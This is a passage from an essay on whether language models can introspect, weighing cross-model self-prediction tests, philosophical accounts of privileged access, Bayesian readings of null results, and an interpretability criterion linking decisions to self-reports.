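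The negative results on correctness are better evidence. Moran and Whiting's exception on MATH shows that their measure can detect a difference between models, though a yes-or-no answer is a coarse way to express confidence. Xiao and colleagues gave their models a fair chance to show a self-advantage by training them, but scored all the questions together.

Binder and colleagues' training failed on long answers, but the same kind of training worked on short ones, which serves as a positive control. *Would this change your answer?* would also have had a positive control if it had included a cross-trained model on the hint questions, where Li and colleagues had found a self-advantage.

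The conduct study comes closest to meeting all four. It had room for an advantage on DiscrimEval, and its overall interval puts the question about the model itself at most 0.03 ahead of the generic question. Blandfort and Pawar also varied how they elicited predictions more than anyone else in the table. Asking which of two situations would produce more of a behaviour, instead of asking for a rate, raised the correlation from +0.04 to +0.22. The models' predictions were consistent when repeated, so random variation does not explain the poor scores.

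Blandfort and Pawar's study lacks a positive control for self-knowledge. Atkinson and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model could provide one, because its early and late versions both usually chose in line with the intended preferences (.82 and .92 agreement), but only the late version could describe its choices. If Blandfort and Pawar's comparison of self and generic questions distinguished the two versions, their null result on ordinary conduct would be much stronger evidence that models lack self-knowledge.

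## Which claims about introspection the failures undermine

A failure to find a self-advantage counts against introspection only with the help of further premises. Spelled out, the sceptical argument is:

1. A system introspects only if it has privileged self-access.
2. A system that has privileged self-access shows a self-advantage.
3. Language models show no self-advantage.
4. Therefore, language models do not introspect.

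The argument is valid, but each of its premises is open to doubt. Song and colleagues take a similar position. They require privileged access for introspection and report no evidence of introspection in the models they tested, but they add that larger or better models may differ.

### Does introspection require privileged access?

Ryle denied that people know their own minds by a special method. He thought they learn about themselves in much the same ways as they learn about others. People have seen more of their own behaviour and can hear their own silent speech, so they often know themselves better than others do. But he thought other people are easier to know in some respects.

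In *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers (2011) bases a version of this view on evidence from psychology. He argues that people work out their own thoughts with the same faculty they use to work out other people's. In their own case the evidence includes inner speech and mental images, which nobody else can perceive, but the faculty still has to interpret them.

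His main illustration comes from experiments in which people argue against their own opinion. Students who oppose higher tuition fees write an essay in favour of them. Some believe they had little choice, while others have signed a form saying they agreed freely. Afterwards, only the students who think they chose freely report weaker opposition, or even support. If the experimenters first ask how important the issue is, these students call it unimportant and then report the same opposition as before.

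Carruthers's explanation is that the students feel bad about freely doing something wrong, so they pick whichever answer makes the essay look less bad. If they had direct access to their real opinion, they would notice that they were lying and feel worse, but giving the answer relieves their discomfort. Other philosophers reply that people sometimes interpret themselves and sometimes have direct access. Carruthers objects that nobody has given a principled account of when each happens. A commenter on his post objected to his own view that, to treat the inner sentence "fees should not go up" as evidence of a belief, a person needs to know that her inner speech usually matches her beliefs, and it is hard to see how she could have checked that without some other access to them.

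If Carruthers is right, people know their own beliefs and decisions by the same method they use to know other people's, so requiring a special method for introspection would exclude people as well as language models. Philosophers disagree about whether to call this kind of self-knowledge introspection. In *How we know our own minds* (2009), Carruthers contrasts his theory with three rivals that accept introspection of beliefs and desires. Byrne, in *Introspection and Evidence*, uses the word more broadly, for whatever unaided means a person has of knowing her present mental states. In that sense, Ryle's John Doe introspects.

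Song and colleagues use the case of a sleeper who learns from a thermometer that he has a fever to argue that introspection requires more than a causal path from a state to a report. They conclude that it also requires privileged access. But the word "unaided" in Byrne's condition already excludes the sleeper, because he relies on an instrument, and it does so without requiring him to do better than a bystander. The case therefore does not show that privileged access is necessary.

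Song and colleagues have a better argument, based on practical use. Introspection would be useful because it would let developers bypass outside evaluators, and a report that an outsider could produce by the same method does not do that. This is a good reason to look for privileged access, but it concerns what developers need rather than what introspection is. Comșa and Shanahan do not require privileged access, and they side with theories on which people apply their understanding of other minds to themselves. They also cite a definition by François Kammerer and Keith Frankish under which a system introspects if it represents its own current mental states in a way that helps it control its behaviour. A system could meet this definition and still describe itself no better than other systems describe it.

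Singh and colleagues allow for both kinds of theory and criticize only the claim that models have a dedicated capacity to inspect their own hidden states. Privileged access is a reasonable requirement for that claim. The null results hardly count against inferential self-knowledge, which would be easier for a model to have. A model that answers questions about itself from general knowledge of language models is doing roughly what Ryle and Carruthers think people do.

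### Better access and different access

Whether privileged access produces a self-advantage depends on what "privileged" means. In Byrne and Boyle's *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (2011), Alex Byrne distinguishes privileged access from peculiar access. A person has privileged access if her beliefs about her own mental states are more likely to amount to knowledge than her beliefs about other people's. She has peculiar access if she can learn about her own states in a way that she cannot use to learn about theirs. Byrne holds that neither entails the other, although peculiar access presumably explains why people have privileged access.

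Peculiar access can be unreliable. Byrne imagines a clairvoyant whose predictions of horse races pop into his head. His method needs no evidence, but he may be wrong most of the time. Access can also be privileged without being peculiar, as a review of *The Opacity of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out. If Carruthers is right, people interpret themselves the same way they interpret others, but the background information they need may be much easier to get in their own case.

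Byrne, like Alston, treats privileged access as comparative, so a model could have it and still predict itself poorly. Naphade and colleagues report this pattern in Qwen3-235B, which predicted its own answers much worse than the other models predicted their own, but still better than other models predicted Qwen's. They suggest that Qwen's answers are unusually erratic, which would make them hard for anyone to predict.

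The sceptical argument works only if "privileged access" means the same thing in both premises, and it is difficult to find a meaning that makes both true. If it means a special method, introspection plausibly requires it, but having a special method does not guarantee a self-advantage. If it means greater reliability than any outsider has, a self-advantage follows almost by definition, but a person would then no longer count as introspecting once a friend could judge her mental states as reliably as she does.

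An outsider can match a model's accuracy in predicting itself by using different information. Suppose model A predicts whether its answers are right by detecting whether it recalled the fact, and is correct 75% of the time. Model B has no access to A's activations but knows which facts are obscure, and its predictions about A are also correct 75% of the time. The self-advantage is zero, even though A has a source of information that B lacks.

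Combining the two predictors could reveal whether A uses different evidence from B, or uses the same evidence differently. Suppose each is right on 75% of two-option questions. If their errors are independent, they agree on 62.5% of questions (0.75² + 0.25²) and are right on 90% of those (0.5625 / 0.625). If A used the same evidence as B in the same way, they would agree on nearly everything and still be right only about 75% of the time. A gain from combining them would not prove that A has a special method, because two outside readers can also notice different things in a question. But the lack of a gain would be better evidence against a special method than a tie between the separate scores.

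The cross-model test measures how much better a model does than an observer, so it gives direct evidence about privileged access in Byrne's sense but only indirect evidence about peculiar access.

### The limits of "models show none"

The premise that language models show no self-advantage is false as stated, because trained models are better than outside observers at predicting their own short answers and what they would answer without a hint. A defender could restrict the premise to the domains with null results, but the argument would then show at most that models do not introspect on those facts under those conditions.

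How far a null result in one domain applies to others depends on whether introspection is a single ability. The essay *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* gives reasons to doubt that it is. An early animal that benefited only from telling day from night would evolve some sensitivity to light, but not colour vision. Likewise, a developer could probably train a model to count the places where two neighbouring positions in the text have identical activations, but there is no reason to expect that model to become good at reporting anything else. Lindsey similarly thinks his own results most likely come from several narrow circuits rather than a general ability to examine thoughts.

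If models have self-knowledge in some areas but not others, a null result about grammar is weak evidence about whether they can detect injected concepts, and Claude's detection of injected concepts is weak evidence about whether it can predict its own conduct. The essay's author also expects such areas of self-knowledge to be few. Models learn mainly by predicting text that other people or systems wrote, and for that a good understanding of humans is more useful than a good understanding of themselves. Later training rewards helpful replies and correct solutions, and a model can judge that a line of reasoning has failed by reading the text, without monitoring its own processing.

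This argument gives a reason for low expectations that doesn't depend on any cross-model test. It is weaker against mechanisms that develop for another purpose and happen to support self-reports. For example, an anomaly detector might help a model identify which parts of a text need closer attention. The essay allows for this but notes that a model would need several more steps to go from detecting an anomaly to representing it as its own.

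Some studies of introspection did not test for privileged access. Tang and colleagues trained models to report internal values, and they say their results are not evidence for or against privileged access in models without fine-tuning. Testing for it would require training a different model to predict the original model's answers. Zeng and colleagues found an own-model advantage in one pair of models, but they do not present it as consistent evidence of privileged access.

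### Self-advantage and metacognitive representation come apart

Many of these tests are based on the idea that a self-advantage is a sign of something inside the model, in the strongest version an internal state that represents another of its internal states. But a system can have a self-advantage without such a state, or such a state without a self-advantage.

| | Self-advantage | No self-advantage |
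|---|---|---|
| **Metacognitive representation** | A woman notices that a headache is starting before anyone else could tell | A student who has just written the essay on fees believes that he no longer opposes the increase, while a friend who saw his earlier survey answers knows better |
| **No metacognitive representation** | A model computes its answer "Fuji" and reports that the second letter would be "u" | A model judges its sampling temperature from the style of its sentence, which any reader could do |

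In an ordinary case of introspection, such as noticing a headache, a person represents her own state and is better placed than others to do so. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) describes a possible counterpart in language models. The researchers altered a model's hidden states at one position, or left them alone, without changing the visible text. They then checked whether the first word of the model's reply correctly gave the position, or "none" if nothing had been altered. They report that the model processes information about its internal state and regulates how that information reaches the report. They call this account a functional metacognitive interpretation. It goes beyond translating a state directly into words. But Singh and colleagues require a model to represent the state as a state, and a processing stage between a state and a report need not do that.

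The "Fuji" case is self-simulation, in which the model gets the letter from its answer, not from a representation of itself answering. The rule of reporting tampering whenever an activation vector has an unusually large norm belongs in the same category.

Byrne's account of belief shows that people may do something similar. Gareth Evans, a philosopher on whom he draws, observed that someone asked whether she thinks there will be a third world war considers the world, not her mind. Byrne treats this as an inference from a premise to a conclusion:

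p

So, I believe that p.

Inferring "I believe that it is raining" from "it is raining" nearly always gives a true conclusion, because whoever infers something from a premise believes the premise. It still looks like a bad argument, since the fact that it is raining is no evidence that anyone believes it. The conclusion can be true even when the premise is false, as when someone who wrongly thinks that she will meet a handsome stranger correctly concludes that she believes it.

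A person can infer that they believe it is raining from the fact that it is raining. This method gives them better access to their own beliefs than others have, and it works only in their own case. The rain does not show that André believes it is raining, but the inference would rarely go wrong for him either if he shared nearly all of that person's beliefs. Likewise, a language model that predicts another model by giving its own answer will do well if the two are nearly identical and badly if they are very different. The target's advantage from predicting itself by self-simulation should therefore shrink as the observer becomes more similar to it, even though the target's method has not changed.

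Byrne's thinker ends up with a thought about her own belief, whereas the model in the "Fuji" case may go straight from "Fuji" to "u" without representing its own belief. But the thinker does not get that thought by inspecting her belief. So if Byrne is right, tests that look for an inner monitor could set a standard that people's knowledge of their own beliefs does not meet.

A system can also represent its own states and still show no advantage on a test. The student with the essay, for example, represents his opinion wrongly. In other cases the representation may be accurate but never reach the report. Lindsey notes that people who cannot speak or write presumably introspect, and that some animals may as well. A possible example is the Qwen model that denied having an injected concept while its activations carried a clear signal of one, although that signal may not amount to a metacognitive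 representation. Finally, an accurate representation may reach the report, but an outsider may do equally well using public evidence.

### Two readings of the same results

In Lindsey's view, a model predicts itself well because it has privileged access to its own learned abstractions. This view makes the positive results of Binder and colleagues compatible with the null results of Song and colleagues on grammar.

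On this reading, similarity is part of the explanation rather than an alternative to it. A close relative can do nearly as well because it has learned nearly the same abstractions. Singh and colleagues make a similar argument about why models describe their own activations better than other models do. A model works with its own representations automatically, while another model must first learn to translate them, so the advantage comes from the network's design and does not indicate a separate kind of processing.

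Lindsey prefers to call predictions of the form "in situation X, I would do Y" self-modelling or self-simulation, and to reserve "introspection" for access to current internal states. A model could therefore fail every cross-model test of its predictions and still introspect in his sense.

Those who consider privileged access necessary for introspection argue that if an outsider with the same information reports a fact as accurately as the model does, the model's report gives no reason to think it introspected, whatever representations it may have. Singh and colleagues argue that without privileged access, a self-report may be only a prediction made from the input. Lindsey himself finds Song and colleagues' definition more compelling than the lightweight one, and he designed his injection experiment so that the answer could not be inferred from the text. Both sides therefore agree that evidence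 for introspection should exclude what an outsider could infer, but they disagree about whether the absence of such evidence in one kind of test is evidence against other kinds of introspection.

The reply is good as a rule about evidence, but it does not show that models lack introspection. A model might use introspection to report a state that an outsider could have guessed. The test could not identify that report as introspective, even though it was.

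### How much a null result should change one's mind

The strength of the evidence can be estimated with Bayes' rule. Suppose someone is 50% confident that a model has a metacognitive representation that feeds its reports on some subject. She thinks a null result has a probability of 0.9 if there is no such representation, since self-simulation would occasionally produce an advantage anyway. If there is one, she puts the probability of a null result at 0.5, because the representation may be noisy or an observer may do equally well from public evidence. After a null result, her confidence should be

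(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.25 / 0.70 ≈ 0.36

The numbers are only illustrative. They show that a null result of this kind is evidence but far from decisive. Other tests would change her view by different amounts, as this table shows.

| Kind of test | Probability of a null result with the representation | Probability of a null result without it | Confidence after a null result |
|---|---|---|---|
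| The example above | 0.5 | 0.9 | 36% |
| A test that can hardly detect an advantage | 0.85 | 0.9 | 49% |
| A sensitive test with a weak observer | 0.2 | 0.9 | 18% |
| A test in which self-simulation often gives an advantage | 0.5 | 0.6 | 45% |

The last row shows that if a model can often succeed through self-simulation, without any metacognitive representation, neither success nor failure is good evidence of whether it has one. With these figures, success would raise her confidence only to 56%, compared with 83% if a model without the representation succeeded 10% of the time.

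A representation that does not influence the model's reports does not affect the test result. If a null result is equally likely with or without such a representation, someone who was 50% confident that the model has one should still be 50% confident after a null result.

In practice she has to consider all three possibilities. Suppose she gives 30% to a metacognitive representation that feeds reports, 20% to one that does not, and 50% to none. After a null result with the probabilities from the example, these become about 19%, 23% and 58%. Her confidence that the model has some metacognitive representation falls only from 50% to 42%, and one that does not feed reports becomes slightly more likely.

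Several null results provide stronger evidence together if they are independent. Four results like the one in the example would reduce a probability of 50% to about 9%. But the actual tests share weaknesses. If untrained models do badly in several studies because they mishandle hypothetical questions about themselves, the failures have the same cause and should count as little more than one failure. And if introspection is a patchwork of separate abilities, null results about different subjects concern different representations, so they should not be multiplied together.

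### Four claims and how far the failures reach

The null results count most directly against the claim that models meet the behavioural definition in the tested domains, because that definition depends on which predictor does better. They count against it only where the test could have found an advantage, and they do not bear on untested models or kinds of behaviour.

 

Failed tests cannot refute the behavioural definition of introspection, which might be correct even if no model met it. Counterexamples can refute it, and there are some against both its necessity and its sufficiency.

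If a developer copied Llama and trained the copy further in mathematics without changing its other answers, the copy would be a stronger model that predicts Llama's answers about countries as well as Llama does. Under the definition, Llama would no longer introspect on those answers, even though Llama had not changed. The definition could exclude close copies, but it would then need a rule for how different an observer has to be.

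A commenter on the post *Introspection in LLMs* imagines a person who, when asked whether he knows where the dish is, replies, "Cupboard. The dish is in the cupboard. Oh, I guess I do know". He has an advantage over other people, but the commenter doubts that he is introspecting. Byrne could answer that people normally learn what they believe in this way, but silently. The example is therefore a counterexample only for those who think that introspection involves looking inward.

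The failures count least against the general claim that language models can introspect, partly because many of them do not concern current mental states, which Byrne takes to be the objects of introspection. Sampling temperature is a software setting. Whether an answer is correct depends on the world as well as the model. How often a model gives in to pushback is a tendency, and people also learn about their tendencies by watching themselves. According to the review of Carruthers's book, a person may have to notice how she has behaved to find out that she is vain, but not to find out that she is thinking about the weather. The tests of word preferences and of labels computed from activations come closer to current states, so their null results are more relevant.

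The failures greatly weaken the case for using self-reports to predict a model's behavior, almost regardless of how introspection is defined. Self-reports are useful to a developer for this purpose if they provide information she could not get as easily elsewhere. Where another model predicts the behavior equally well, the model's own account adds little, even if it comes from genuine introspection. The account may still be accurate and convenient, and combining it with the other model's predictions could help where their errors differ. Binder and colleagues also hoped that self-reports might shed light on models' moral status. The null results have little bearing on that use, because nobody has known correct answers against which to check reports of feelings.

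### A criterion that looks inside the model

In October 2026, Atkinson and colleagues proposed a test of self-reports that needs no outside observer. They reserve "introspection" for reports that are accurate and grounded, where a grounded report arises from the process it describes. They reasoned that if a model's reports about its decisions are grounded, the same parts of the network should matter when it makes a decision and when it describes how it decides.

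They tested this on models that choose products for fictional characters with hidden preferences. They took an early version of their trained model, which chose well but described its choices badly, and a late version that did both well. From each version, they trained small sets of extra weights on one new character at a time, which gave 32 matched pairs. Both models in each pair chose in line with the character's preferences, but only one described those preferences accurately.

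For each model, the researchers estimated how much each part of the extra weights contributed to its decisions and to its self-reports. They then measured how similar the two patterns were, on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. The average was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones, a difference of 0.26 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.36). In the accurate reporters, the parts that mattered most for both tasks were around layer 38 of 64. In the inaccurate ones, the parts that mattered most for decisions were around layer 49.

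They also checked the estimates by intervention. They ranked the extra weights by their importance for one task, switched on only the top few and measured how much of the effect on the other task returned. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer components to recover a given share of that effect.

The method cannot yet reliably tell whether an individual model reports accurately. The accurate reporters' scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, compared with 0.10 for the inaccurate ones. If both groups' scores were normally distributed, a cutoff of 0.2 would identify about 70% of the accurate reporters and wrongly pass about 12% of the inaccurate ones. Atkinson and colleagues treat a high score as evidence that a report is faithful, but they do not treat a low score as strong evidence that it is unfaithful. They suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct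 confabulator", a model that gives true reports through a process unconnected to its decisions. The experiment also covered only simple preferences over five attributes, and the researchers analysed the added weights rather than whole models.

The criterion addresses Byrne's question about method, which comparing accuracy across models does not answer. Two models could predict the first one's choices equally well even if only the first used the machinery that makes those choices. But a model that simulated itself would also use that machinery, so a high score does not show that the model represents its own states.

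Singh and colleagues look for nearly the opposite sign, a second-order process that researchers can separate from the first-order one, which they treat as the practical signature of metacognitive representation. Lindsey describes a circuit that judges whether a model knows about someone and is separate from the circuits that retrieve the facts. He does not count this as introspection, because the circuit may not examine the model's activations at all. A system with a genuine inner monitor might show both signs, with its decisions and reports sharing an early cause and a separate process reading that cause for the report. To find such a system, researchers would have to trace the route from the decision to the report as well as measure how much the two overlap.
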